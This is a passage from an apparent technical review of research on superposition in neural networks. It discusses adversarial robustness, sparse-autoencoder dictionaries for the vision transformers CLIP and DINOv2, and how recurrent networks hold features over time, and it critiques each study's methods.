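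The correlations also result partly from how the effect of an attack is measured. Stevinson and colleagues calculate an attack's effect on each class from the network's own gradients. Because the last layer is linear, that effect is the inner product of the class direction with the approximate movement of the activation vector. In two dimensions, an attack that reaches class *t* from class *s* almost has to move the activation vector roughly along wₜ − wₛ, which makes a high correlation likely.

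A wider layer also didn't make the vision transformer robust. With two dimensions for ten classes, it classified 57.6% of clean images and 11.5% of attacked images correctly. With ten dimensions, it classified 89.1% and 13.8% correctly. Stevinson and colleagues argue that vulnerability isn't due only to low capacity, because accuracy on blurred and noisy images improved with width. But widening the layer removed most of the overlap between classes and hardly improved accuracy on attacked images. The attacks may exploit overlap in earlier layers, or they may not depend on overlap at all. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

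They also note that ordinary classifiers often have more classes than dimensions. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, for example, reads 1,000 classes from 512 dimensions. This is one of the few cases in a real network where researchers know the number of features without an SAE. But it is a weak form of superposition because the network only has to pick out one class at a time, as in the experiment by Roe and Goldstein.

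### When adversarial training adds features

If superposition causes vulnerability, adversarial training should reduce it. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that it sometimes does the opposite. They fit an SAE to a layer, calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation and define the number of effective features as

F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

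Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. The paper's measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons, and values above 1 count as superposition. In toy models, this measure correlated at 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the weights.

They trained simple fully connected networks, small convolutional networks and ResNet-18 against PGD attacks of increasing strength. The effect depended on how hard the task was for the network. F rose to as much as twice its original value with two classes of handwritten digits or clothing, but fell by up to 60% with ten classes. Very narrow single-layer networks lost features on every task, while wide ones gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers lost features and later layers gained many, with larger gains in wider networks.

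The results of Gorton and Lewis may not contradict this. Their ResNet18 had to distinguish 1,000 classes, and Bereska and colleagues would expect a hard task to reduce the number of features. Gorton and Lewis's toy models also had far fewer dimensions than features. The studies also use different measures: one measures how well an SAE reconstructs the activations, and the other how evenly its latents contribute to them.

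F can exceed 2 in a layer of two neurons without any superposition, as in the earlier example of an SAE that adds a diagonal latent to two perpendicular features. Bereska and colleagues acknowledge that absolute counts depend on the SAE and recommend comparing counts only between SAEs with the same settings. Even those comparisons can mislead if adversarial training changes the size of the activations, because a fixed L1 penalty suppresses more latents when activations are small. Bereska and colleagues also report most of the changes as ratios, but a layer that goes from 0.3 to 0.6 effective features per neuron doubles its count and still has no superposition by their definition.

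Their results are therefore good evidence against the rule that robust networks represent fewer features, but weaker evidence that superposition can increase while a network becomes more robust.

### Real but brittle features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, explained adversarial examples without mentioning superposition. Images contain patterns that help predict the class but that a small change can erase or reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy uses these brittle patterns along with sturdier ones, and an attacker changes the brittle ones.

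The best-known experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" altered images so that a classifier would mistake them for another class, then labeled them with that wrong class. The new training set looked mislabeled to a person, but a second classifier trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labeled images. The alterations must therefore have contained information about the class they imitated, rather than only exploiting flaws peculiar to the first classifier.

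Gorton and Lewis reply that attacks through superposition would also contain such information, because these attacks activate combinations of features that are useful in their own right. This is possible, but they don't test it. Stevinson and colleagues attribute brittleness to the network as well as the data, since the same feature could be robust in a network that gives it a perpendicular direction and brittle in one where it interferes with the decision.

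The two accounts can also be combined. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training makes a network drop its brittle features, which leaves fewer to pack into the same dimensions. Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, multiplying the values of 30 features by 6 to make them robust and those of the other 70 by 0.2 to make them brittle. After adversarial training, the model had dropped all 70 brittle features and no others at each of the four sparsity levels tested. At the two highest sparsity levels, a normally trained model kept all 100 features.

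The exact match is less surprising given the size of the attack. The attack's length was 10% of the average input's length, which is mostly determined by the large features. With these settings, the attack's length is roughly 1, while a brittle feature's value never exceeds 0.2. The attack could therefore overwhelm any brittle feature, and leaving one out added very little to the loss. Elimadi also chose sparsity levels at which adversarial training was already known to drop more features than ordinary training.

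The paper adds that dropped features interfere more than the ones the model keeps. But its interference matrix, as printed, is WWᵀ, which compares the 20 hidden units with one another. Comparing the 100 features would require WᵀW, so this part of the explanation lacks support. The proposal also does not explain why the wide networks of Bereska and colleagues gained features.

None of the toy experiments can show which of the two accounts is right. In the networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained on artificial data, attacks stopped working once every class had its own dimension, but that data contained no brittle patterns for an attacker to use. A better test would reduce overlap throughout a real image classifier without changing its training data. If brittle patterns are the main reason attacks work, the classifier would still be easy to fool. Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to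 reduce overlap like this.

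## Vision transformers: dictionaries for CLIP and DINOv2

Vision transformers have a reputation for being harder to interpret than convolutional networks. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls them more "polysemantic" and cites three works in support. Two of these, an analysis of language transformers and the toy-model paper by Elhage and colleagues, don't compare the two architectures. The third does, but the units it compares may not be equivalent.

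### Units in ResNets and vision transformers

In that third work, Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, scored the units in the second-to-last layer of several ImageNet classifiers:

1. Collect the images that activate a unit most strongly.
2. Use a model such as CLIP to turn each image into a vector, so that images with similar content get similar vectors.
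3. Calculate the unit's clarity, which is the average cosine similarity between all pairs of these vectors.
4. Calculate its polysemanticity by splitting the vectors into two clusters, adding up each cluster, and subtracting the cosine similarity of the two sums from 1.

A unit that responds to two kinds of image whose vectors are perpendicular has a polysemanticity of 1. In user studies with over 200 participants, the scores' correlations with people's judgments were above 0.74.

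ResNets had clearer units than vision transformers. Among ResNets, the narrow ResNet18 was more polysemantic than wider models, and a ResNet50 with more extensive training had clearer units than the standard one.

Dreyer and colleagues attribute the gap between architectures to ReLU, which ResNets use and vision transformers often don't. This explanation weakens the result as evidence about superposition. The last vector before a vision transformer's classifier normally comes from the residual stream, where features need not align with single entries. If Dreyer and colleagues scored those entries, perpendicular features that weren't aligned with them would look polysemantic even without superposition. The width of the layer could also contribute, since a standard ViT-B has 768 dimensions there and a ResNet50 has 2,048. A fairer comparison would use networks of equal width and score the hidden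 units of the transformer's MLPs, which pass through a nonlinearity.

Single entries in a vision transformer are plausibly harder to interpret than channels in a ResNet, but this wouldn't show that vision transformers have more superposition.

### What activates the latents

Most work on vision transformers trains SAEs on the residual stream instead of studying single entries of the activation vector. The two most commonly used models are CLIP, in the versions whose image encoder is a vision transformer, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without labels or captions.

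Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on layer 11 of CLIP and DINOv2, which each have 12 layers and 768 dimensions. One CLIP latent responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the sidewalk pattern of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. Another responded to crashes in photographs and cartoons. The DINOv2 latent closest to the Brazil latent also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most showed lamps.

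Stevens and colleagues conclude that learning from text gave CLIP abstract concepts that DINOv2 lacks. That's plausible, but it rests on a few examples and one dictionary per model, and SAEs can miss features that a network has.

Two other studies compared latents with the original units more systematically. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) developed a score for how monosemantic a unit is, along with a benchmark from a large user study. SAE latents were considerably more monosemantic than the original units of models such as CLIP. They also formed hierarchies similar to those defined by experts, such as iNaturalist's classification of species.

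Kim and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. They labeled 6,600 latents by hand, 200 per layer. They also rated a mix of latents and raw units without knowing which was which, and found the latents more interpretable in every layer, as did 16 non-experts. Latents in the middle layers were harder to interpret than those in early or late layers, and some represented things like the gap between two objects.

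The raw units appear to be entries of the residual stream, so we would expect the latents to have an advantage over them whether the features overlap or are only rotated. The advantage is good evidence that a vision transformer's features don't line up with the entries of its residual stream. Random-network and random-dictionary controls like those for language models would show how much of the advantage comes from what the network learned.

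### What changing a latent does

Stevens and colleagues also tested whether latents affect the output. They changed one latent at a time and added the SAE's original reconstruction error back to the rebuilt vector, so that only the chosen latent differed.

Suppressing a "blue feathers" latent in CLIP changed the predicted species for a photograph of a blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. Suppressing "yellow feathers" changed a prediction from tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. In DINOv2, suppressing a "sand" latent changed the labels of sandy patches to "earth, ground" and "water" and left other patches mostly unaffected. These changes fit the latents' descriptions, but they are individual examples, with no success rate reported over a larger set.

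A latent that is inactive on a patch contributes nothing to that patch's vector, so setting it to zero there changes nothing, however much its direction overlaps with others. Stevens and colleagues interpret the unaffected patches as a sign that the latents' directions are almost perpendicular, but patches where the latent is inactive would be unaffected even if the directions overlapped.

Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured how often such edits work. They trained SAEs with 49,152 latents on every layer of CLIP ViT-B/32. To test a latent, they set it to a large fixed value on every patch and recorded the change in the probability CLIP assigned to each of 5,000 words. Their steerability score is the sum of the squared changes, which is about 1 if all the probability moves to one word and about 0.1 if it spreads evenly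 over ten words.

Of 12,000 latents tested in layer 11, 1,322 scored above 0.1 and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to one word. A similar share of the residual stream's original entries was steerable. But in a sample of a quarter of each kind, the latents together could steer the model toward about 550 words, compared with about 50 for the entries.

This tenfold difference partly reflects the number of units. A quarter of the latents is 12,288 and a quarter of the entries is 192, so the sample had one reachable word for every 22 latents, compared with one for every four entries. Some latents may have steered toward the same words. Comparing the latents with an equal number of random directions would be more informative.

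We also can't use steering to count the model's features. Suppose ten words have directions evenly spaced in a plane. Moving an image's vector far enough along any of these directions makes its word the best match, even if the plane never held information about ten things at once. Joseph and colleagues also note that a latent can score well while promoting unrelated words, such as "carrot" and "organization".

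They then removed latents to make CLIP rely less on misleading cues. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, CLIP classifies gender less accurately for people whose hair color is unusual for their gender in the data. Removing latents for blond hair raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 77.8% to 81.1% in the best layers, while removing original entries barely helped. The percentages are all multiples of 1/180, and if the group has 180 images, the gain is six images.

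On Waterbirds, where the background can suggest the wrong kind of bird, worst-group accuracy rose only from 22.4% to 24.6%. Looser selection rules, which allowed some loss of accuracy in the other groups, gave worst-group accuracies of 86.7% on CelebA and 36.6% on Waterbirds.

Removing latents had its clearest effect under typographic attacks, in which someone writes the name of a wrong class on an image. Joseph and colleagues removed 495 latents that responded to written text or had directions similar to those that did. Accuracy under attack rose from 54% to 79% on one benchmark and by four to six percentage points on two others, while ordinary ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.7 points. Together, these latents clearly affect how CLIP responds to writing, but the experiment doesn't show that each one is a separate feature.

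*Beyond Interpretability* (2025) also uses SAE latents to steer CLIP without labels. It changes the vector of the CLS token, an extra token that belongs to no patch and collects information about the whole image. In the larger ViT-L/14, steering the final layer raised classification accuracy on all three datasets tested, though by less than in ViT-B/16. Higher accuracy shows that the latents can influence the output, but predicting how a particular edit will change the answer is a stronger test of the latents' descriptions.

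### Following latents through the layers

Kim and colleagues tested both the latents and the connections between them. Their residual replacement model represents the residual stream at each layer as SAE latents plus an error term. It averages each latent over the image's tokens, which avoids tracing how hundreds of tokens exchange information through attention.

To find a circuit, they start in the last layer with the latents that matter most for the predicted class, then work backward, selecting the latents in each layer with the strongest effect on those already chosen. They estimate each effect by multiplying the latent's difference from its usual value by a gradient. Gradients in vision transformers are noisy, so they apply a correction.

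The table shows how much of the score for the target class these circuits accounted for, averaged over circuit sizes and 1,500 ImageNet images.

| Units in the circuit | Supervised transformer | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random entries | 24.9% | 24.7% | 25.0% |
| Selected entries | 61.4% | 42.8% | 32.4% |
| Random latents | 30.2% | 27.5% | 27.0% |
| Selected latents | 94.1% | 85.1% | 82.3% |

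The latents therefore give much more compact explanations than single entries. This doesn't require superposition, because even a feature perpendicular to all the others could be spread over hundreds of entries, and describing it would then take all of those entries but only one latent.

Removing selected latents also weakened the later latents in the circuit by 54–55% on average, compared with 31–36% for random circuits. The difference is evidence that the connections are partly real, although removing latents from random circuits also had a substantial effect.

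The best test of individual latents involved misleading cues in seven ImageNet classes. Freight cars, for example, often have graffiti on them. In one image, the circuit for "freight car" included latents for graffiti, containers and wheels. Kim and colleagues removed the graffiti latent and a misleading latent for each of the other six classes.

They then checked how well the model's scores separated images containing the actual object from images containing only the misleading cue. The average area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect separation, rose from 0.854 to 0.904. ImageNet accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyzes every training image in a class reached an AUC of 0.917.

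This result passes the fourth test more convincingly than the bird examples. The description of each latent predicts what should happen, the effect carries over from one image to others, and overall accuracy barely changes.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a dictionary of 32,000 latents for the last layer of DINOv2-B. The model has 768 dimensions and processes each image as 261 tokens: 256 patches, a CLS token and four registers. Registers are extra tokens that, like the CLS token, aren't tied to any patch.

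Fel and colleagues required every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activation vectors so that the dictionary would depend less on the random seed. Their SAE uses about eight latents per token and explains over 88% of the variance in the activations.

In CLIP, the SAEs of Joseph and colleagues had 300–700 active latents per patch, compared with 20–50 per token for SAEs on the language model GPT-2. Joseph and colleagues suggest that vision and language models differ fundamentally in sparsity. If CLIP had 700 active features in 768 dimensions, there would be little room for the kind of superposition in the toy models, which depends on few features being active at once. But the number of active latents depends on the SAE's penalty, and the DINOv2 dictionary uses only eight. The two dictionaries also differ in model, layer and reconstruction quality, so their counts don't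 settle how sparse a vision transformer's features are.

Fel and colleagues then asked which latents matter for different tasks. Each task uses a linear head, which takes the inner product of a token's vector with a weight vector u for each output. Apart from constants and reconstruction error, that output is

z₁(d₁ · u) + z₂(d₂ · u) + …

where zᵢ is the value of latent *i* and dᵢ is its direction. A latent's importance is its average value times dᵢ · u. If a latent averages 0.2 and its inner product with a class's weights is 3, it contributes 0.6 to that class's score on average.

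Classification used a wide range of latents, while segmentation (labeling each part of an image) and depth estimation used fewer. Fel and colleagues suggest this may be because classification has more outputs. The most important latents for each task pointed in more similar directions than random latents did.

**Classification.** For many classes, one of the most important latents was active everywhere except on the object. For example, a latent linked to rabbits was active on the patches around a rabbit but stopped activating when Fel and colleagues removed the rabbit from the image. A heat map of this latent would wrongly make it look as if the model relied on the background.

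**Segmentation.** All of the 50 most important latents responded to the edges of objects. Their directions formed a tight cluster.

To study depth estimation, Fel and colleagues removed particular cues from images, for instance by blurring shadows, and measured how the latents changed. The latents fell into three main groups, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in fine texture.

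Hundreds of latents were active only on the registers and represented properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur, but only one was exclusive to the CLS token.

The importance scores show what a linear head can extract from DINOv2's activations. Because the heads are linear, removing a latent's contribution must change the head's output by the calculated amount, but this doesn't show whether DINOv2 itself uses the latent in earlier layers.

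### Where the dictionary departs from the standard account

Fel and colleagues began with a strict version of the standard account, in which a model has many more features than dimensions, only a few features are active at once, and their directions are almost perpendicular. Several of their results don't fit this account well.

The directions in the dictionary overlapped more than random ones would. Many lay close to a smaller subspace, while other parts of the space had few latents. Some of this may come from the SAE, because, as Fel and colleagues point out, SAE training favors placing more latents where activations vary most. Requiring each direction to be an average of activation vectors could also make the directions more alike, especially if the activations share a common component.

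Some latents came in opposite pairs, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. In the toy models, an opposite pair meant two sparse features sharing a dimension. Fel and colleagues instead interpret the pairs as two ends of one scale. An SAE's latents can't be negative, so it needs two to represent one quantity that can be positive or negative. If they are right, counting both latents as separate features would overstate the number of features.

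Three latents were active throughout the dataset and represented whether a token was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. These features aren't sparse, so on the toy models' account there is less reason to expect them to share dimensions.

Latents that were often active together had only slightly more similar directions (a correlation of 0.28), and some positive correlation follows automatically from how an SAE reconstructs vectors. Words that occurred together, by contrast, often had similar directions in the word-compression networks of Prieto and colleagues.

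Fel and colleagues also examined the activation vectors without using the SAE. The vectors from a single image varied along relatively few dimensions and changed smoothly from patch to patch, even after the researchers removed information about each patch's position. This is stronger evidence about DINOv2 than the shape of the dictionary, because it doesn't depend on how they trained the SAE.

### Mixtures of archetypes

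Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski Representation Hypothesis to explain these patterns. In this account, features come in groups, and each group has a set of reference points called archetypes. A token's vector is a sum of contributions from a few groups. Each contribution is a weighted average of that group's archetypes, with nonnegative weights that sum to 1.

Take a group for animals with three archetypes in a plane:

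- cat = (0, 0)
- rabbit = (4, 0)
- fox = (0, 4)

Every weighted average of these points lies in the triangle between them. A patch that is 25% cat, 50% rabbit and 25% fox gets (2, 1) from this group. A color group adds the archetypes white = (0, 0) and brown = (1, 1). If the same patch is half brown, it gets another (0.5, 0.5), so its full vector is (2.5, 1.5). The set of all possible sums is the Minkowski sum of the triangle and the line segment from white to brown.

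In the standard account, a rabbit feature can keep growing along its direction. In Fel and colleagues' account, the animal contribution can't go beyond the rabbit archetype, and moving it closer to that archetype makes it less like a cat or a fox. They suggest that this may explain why steering a model too far along a direction stops helping or makes things worse.

The example also shows why the parts can be hard to recover. The vector (2.5, 1.5) could equally come from a white animal that is 62.5% rabbit and 37.5% fox. Fel and colleagues show that the groups are ambiguous too. For instance, a line segment of length 2 could be one group or the sum of two groups that each contribute a segment of length 1. They argue that researchers would need information from earlier layers or attention weights to separate the groups.

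Without the color group, a linear readout with a constant can recover all three animal weights exactly. The rabbit weight is the first coordinate divided by 4, the fox weight is the second divided by 4, and the cat weight is 1 minus the other two. An SAE might use one latent for each archetype, giving three latents in two dimensions. Having more latents than dimensions would not mean that the network had packed in extra information, because the weights add up to 1 and so contain only two independent quantities.

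Attention gives the hypothesis some theoretical support. Each attention head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, and the layer adds the heads' outputs together. This matches the hypothesis, but only for the attention output of one layer, because the residual stream also contains the outputs of MLPs and earlier layers. The values also depend on the image, so the proof doesn't establish that different images share the same archetypes.

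The experiments don't settle this either. In one, Fel and colleagues fitted archetypes to the tokens of single images, and about ten per image were enough to reconstruct the tokens better than the SAE did. But the SAE used the same dictionary for every image. Since ten archetypes can span at most nine dimensions, the experiment confirms that the tokens of one image occupy few dimensions. To test for archetypes, researchers would need to compare this fit with an unrestricted nine-dimensional one, or find archetypes that work across images.

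In another experiment, straight lines between two tokens' vectors quickly moved away from real activations, while paths through neighboring tokens stayed close to them. Fel and colleagues interpret this as support for the hypothesis. But a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The result is consistent with the hypothesis only if different tokens use different groups, or if real activations fill just part of the region.

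In a third experiment, archetypes tended to be active in clusters, as they would if they belonged to groups. Fel and colleagues describe all of this evidence as preliminary and say that other geometries could produce the same patterns. The evidence gives good reason to doubt that DINOv2's features are simply thousands of nearly perpendicular directions, but weaker reason to favor archetypes over other geometries.

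### Features shared between networks

CLIP and DINOv2 have very similar architectures, so if CLIP really has concepts such as "Brazil" that DINOv2 lacks, the difference must come from their training.

Thasarathan and colleagues introduced universal sparse autoencoders in 2025 to find features that several networks share. Each network has its own encoder and decoder, with one set of latents shared by all the networks. During training, one network's encoder turns its activations into latents, and every decoder uses those latents to reconstruct its own network's activations. A latent that helps reconstruct the activations of every network is a candidate for a shared feature.

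Thasarathan and colleagues found latents for colors, textures, parts and objects shared among DINOv2, SigLIP (a relative of CLIP) and a transformer trained on ImageNet labels. All three networks are vision transformers, so the results bear more on differences in training than in architecture. The objective used to learn the latents also favors ones that predict several networks at once. Including a convolutional network would make this a better test of whether architecture matters.

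In the transformer trained on ImageNet labels, Kim and colleagues found latents that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover the full range of angles, like the curve detectors in the convolutional network InceptionV1. They also traced how the transformer computes one of these latents. Color-contrast latents in the first layer feed a line detector, which feeds a simple curve detector and then a more complex one. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same way.

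This is good evidence that both architectures can learn similar features and combine them in similar ways, at least for simple shapes. Kim and colleagues didn't compare the angles between feature directions in the two networks, so their results don't show whether the networks also pack those features similarly.

They also found features that reflect the transformer's design. A corner detector in the first layer responded to a corner within a single patch but not to the same corner split across several. Other latents responded to particular rows, columns or patches. Unlike InceptionV1, whose grid already records location, a vision transformer adds position information to its vectors.

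In DINOv2, Fel and colleagues could decode a patch's exact position almost perfectly from the early layers, where this information occupied many dimensions. Accuracy fell sharply after layer 8, and by the final layers position occupied only a two-dimensional plane. A vision transformer's early layers therefore have to share their dimensions between visual features and detailed information about position.

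## Recurrent networks: remembering features over time

A vision transformer's early layers have to represent both visual features and position, but each patch has its own vector. A recurrent network has a single state for all the inputs it has processed. If it must distinguish a feature that arrived three steps ago from the same feature arriving now, the state needs a different direction for each. Memory therefore takes up dimensions even when the input has few features.

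In *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs Under Memory Demands*, Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026) use the term "temporal superposition" for a state that holds the same features at several ages but has fewer dimensions than feature-age pairs. They studied it using the k-delay task, in which a network must output each input *k* steps after receiving it. With a delay of 2, the inputs 0.3, 0, 0.9, 0, 0 should produce the outputs 0, 0, 0.3, 0, 0.9.

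With a delay of *k* steps, the network must at every step output the input from *k* steps ago and store the *k* newer inputs. For *d* features, it must therefore keep track of d(k + 1) feature-age pairs. Ten features at a delay of 2 make 30 pairs. At a delay of 0 there is nothing to remember, and the task is the same as the static toy model's.

### Where an old input goes

The networks have the form

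hₜ = W_x xₜ + W_h σ(hₜ₋₁), yₜ = τ(W_yᵀ hₜ)

where W_x, W_h and W_y are matrices. Sharma and colleagues trained three versions. The linear network leaves out both σ and τ, and the nonlinear network uses ReLU for both. The third version has a linear recurrence and a ReLU on the output only. They call it a state-space model, but it applies the same matrices at every step, unlike selective models such as Mamba.

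If the recurrence is linear and the state starts at zero, substituting the formula into itself gives

hₜ = W_x xₜ + W_h W_x xₜ₋₁ + W_h² W_x xₜ₋₂ + …

An input of age *s* therefore lies along the direction w_s = W_hˢ W_x. The hidden state is a weighted sum of these directions, as in the standard account of superposition, with one direction for each feature-age pair.

Suppose W_h rotates a two-dimensional state by 90 degrees and shrinks it to 0.8 of its length, and a new input adds (1, 0) to the state. One step later, that contribution is (0, 0.8), and over the next four steps it becomes (−0.64, 0), (0, −0.51), (0.41, 0) and (0, 0.33).

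Almost any linear recurrence gives every past input some direction in its state, so whether the state is in superposition depends on how many pairs of a feature and its age (the number of steps since it appeared) can be read back.

### How much a random code can hold

Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017), in *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, had worked out the capacity of recurrent networks that use random directions. Their basic network has N neurons and stores a sequence of M symbols from an alphabet of D:

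1. Each symbol has a random vector of N numbers, which the network adds to its state.
2. Between symbols, the network multiplies its state by a fixed matrix that preserves lengths, such as one that shuffles the entries. The same symbol at two positions therefore has two nearly perpendicular directions.
3. To recall the symbol from K steps ago, a readout undoes K multiplications, compares the result with every symbol's vector and picks the best match.

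When M is large, the strength of the correct match relative to the noise from the other symbols is √(N/M), whatever distribution the random vectors come from. The alphabet's size matters much less, because the number of neurons needed per stored symbol grows only with the logarithm of D.

According to one of Frady and colleagues' approximations, a network needs about 43 neurons per stored symbol to achieve a 1% error rate with 1,024 possible symbols. A network of 1,000 neurons could then store 23 symbols, so its 1,000 dimensions would represent about 23,500 possible symbol-position pairs, with only 23 active at once. The network can represent so many pairs because the readout picks one symbol for each position, which is easier than estimating every value.

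The total information that can be retrieved peaks at about half a bit per neuron, when the readout gets many individual symbols wrong. This total grows in proportion to the number of neurons. *Short-Term Memory in Orthogonal Neural Networks* (White, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2004) had already found that the memory capacity of linear recurrent networks scales with their size.

Steps without a symbol add no noise, so a network can remember further back when its inputs are rare. Sparsity brings the same benefit in the static toy model, but here the inputs are sparse over time.

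Frady and colleagues also trained the symbol vectors and the readout while keeping the recurrent matrix random, and the trained network did no better than one with random codes. Sharma and colleagues trained the recurrent matrix as well. Their task also requires the network to use each input after only one delay, so training can arrange all the directions for that moment.

### Two kinds of interference

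**Projection interference** occurs when a readout meant for inputs of one age also responds to inputs of another. In the rotating example with a delay of 1, the readout (0, 1.25) recovers an input of age 1 correctly. But it also multiplies an input of age 3 by −0.64 and one of age 5 by 0.41, so part of the age-5 input reappears in the output four steps late.

**Composition interference** occurs when several inputs add up to a state that a different input would also produce. In the same example, inputs of 1 at ages 1 and 3 add up to (0, 0.288). A single input of 0.36 at age 1 produces the same state, so no readout can distinguish the two histories.

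Sharma and colleagues derived how both kinds contribute to the expected loss of a linear network. Let r_s be the inner product of the readout with w_s, which is the factor by which an input of age *s* appears in the output. An input arrives at each step with probability *p*, and its value has mean μ and mean square ν. With one feature, the expected squared error at any step after the first *k* is a constant-free sum of four terms:

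| Term | Formula | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Task error | pν(r_k − 1)² | Moves the reading of the due input toward 1 |
| Projection interference | pν Σ r_s², over ages other than *k* | Moves all other readings toward 0 |
| Mean correction | −2p²μ² Σ r_s, over ages other than *k* | Rewards positive readings at other ages |
| Composition interference | p²μ² Σ r_s r_s′, over ordered pairs of different ages | Rewards readings of opposite sign, which cancel |

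The mean correction appears because the network has no bias. If the inputs are positive on average, so is the correct output, and the network can use some interference to raise its average output. Adding a bias to the output removes this term.

Sparsity changes the relative sizes of the terms because two of them depend on *p* and the other two on *p*². For input values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the coefficient pν is 1.3 times as large as p²μ² when an input arrives at every step, and 133 times as large when one arrives at 1% of steps. Task error and projection interference therefore dominate when inputs are rare. The derivation assumes that inputs are independent over time, and correlated inputs would add terms.

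### Why old inputs spiral inward

A linear network with two neurons, trained at a delay of 3, arranged the directions for inputs of different ages in a spiral. Each time step rotated the stored inputs and shrank them, so old inputs faded toward zero. Early in training, the directions all pointed toward the readout. They began to rotate apart only after about 15,000 of the 50,000 training steps.

The shrinking prevents old inputs from accumulating. Its long-run rate depends on the spectral radius, the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of W_h. Sharma and colleagues prove that if the spectral radius is 1 or more, the average loss grows without limit as sequences get longer, except for weights that satisfy certain conditions exactly.

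Rotation separates inputs by age, so that each input points toward the readout when it is due to be output. The evidence that a spiral is the best arrangement is empirical. Sharma and colleagues trained networks across a grid of possible recurrent matrices, for two delays and three levels of sparsity, and the lowest loss was always in the region where states spiral inward.

Shrinking also weakens an input before it is due. Frady and colleagues quantify this tradeoff for random codes. If the network multiplies its state by λ at every step of an endless sequence, the signal-to-noise ratio for an input of age K is

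λᴷ √(N(1 − λ²))

This is largest when λ² = K/(K + 1), so the best λ is 0.87 for an age of 3 and 0.94 for an age of 7. Longer delays require slower forgetting, but this leaves more old inputs in the state.

The linear spiral isn't superposition in the strict sense. Sharma and colleagues note that a network's linear memory capacity is at most its number of neurons. Dozens of past inputs can each have their own direction in the space of two neurons, but a linear readout can recover at most two inputs' worth of information.

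### The half-space behind a ReLU readout

As in the static toy model, a ReLU on the output removes negative interference. For a single feature, an input whose direction points away from the readout has no effect on the output if no other input is active. Half of the state space is therefore free of projection interference, and the network does best to keep each input in this half until it is due at age *k*.

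At a delay of 3, a linear recurrence can do this by rotating the state by 90 degrees at each step. A new input starts at a right angle to the readout, points directly away from it after one step, is at a right angle again after two and points toward it after three, for a total rotation of 270 degrees. The best network that Sharma and colleagues trained at this delay, with no input at 99% of steps, rotated its state by 269.9 degrees and had a spectral radius of 0.43. An input points toward the readout again at age 7, but the readout's response to it is then only about 3% of what it was at age 3.

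The arrangement works less well when inputs arrive close together. In the same example, an input of age 1 contributes about −5.4 for every +1 from a due input of the same size. If both are active, their sum is negative and the ReLU outputs zero, so the network loses the due input. Sharma and colleagues suggest that this is why networks trained on dense inputs use a different arrangement.

The table shows the total rotation between an input's arrival and its output, for the best of 100 networks in each setting. Sparsity is the share of steps without an input.

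| Delay | Sparsity 0% | Sparsity 70% | Sparsity 90% | Sparsity 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79° | 274° | 268° | 273° |
| 3 | 82° | 269° | 270° | 270° |
| 5 | 86° | 797° | 257° | 232° |
| 7 | 94° | 107° | 265° | 248° |

The directions stay within about a quarter turn when inputs are dense, much like those of a linear network, and usually cover about three quarters of a turn when inputs are sparse. At a delay of 7, Sharma and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of 200 sparsity levels and averaged the best 50. As inputs became sparser, the rotation changed abruptly from about 90 to about 270 degrees and the spectral radius fell. They call the change in rotation a phase transition. The pattern has exceptions, such as the network at a delay of 5 that rotated its state through more than two full turns.

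A linear recurrence also can't always keep every waiting input in the free half. At a delay of 7 and 99% sparsity, the best network rotated its state by about 35 degrees per step, so the inputs of ages 0 to 6 spanned 212 degrees, more than the free half's 180. When this happens, networks put the longest directions in the free half and leave some of the shorter ones, which cause less interference, outside it.

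### Forgetting with a nonlinear recurrence

Adding a ReLU to the recurrence lets a network move inputs in ways that a fixed rotation can't. With sparse inputs, the best nonlinear networks kept every input in the free half until it was due, then moved it out.

Networks with a ReLU could also forget an input completely. If an old input has moved the state to (−0.5, −0.3), the next ReLU sets the state to (0, 0), which erases the input. A linear recurrence with a spiral can only make the input fade. Sudden forgetting leaves more of the state for inputs that the network still needs.

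In a nonlinear network, however, a feature has a fixed direction at each age only if inputs are so rare that one is active at a time. With ReLU, doubling a positive input then doubles its effect at every later step. When two inputs are active, one can change which entries the ReLU sets to zero, and so change the other's effect. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) describes networks that stored a sequence on a doughnut-shaped surface and changed the surface's geometry as they recalled the items, so a list of fixed directions would describe that memory poorly.

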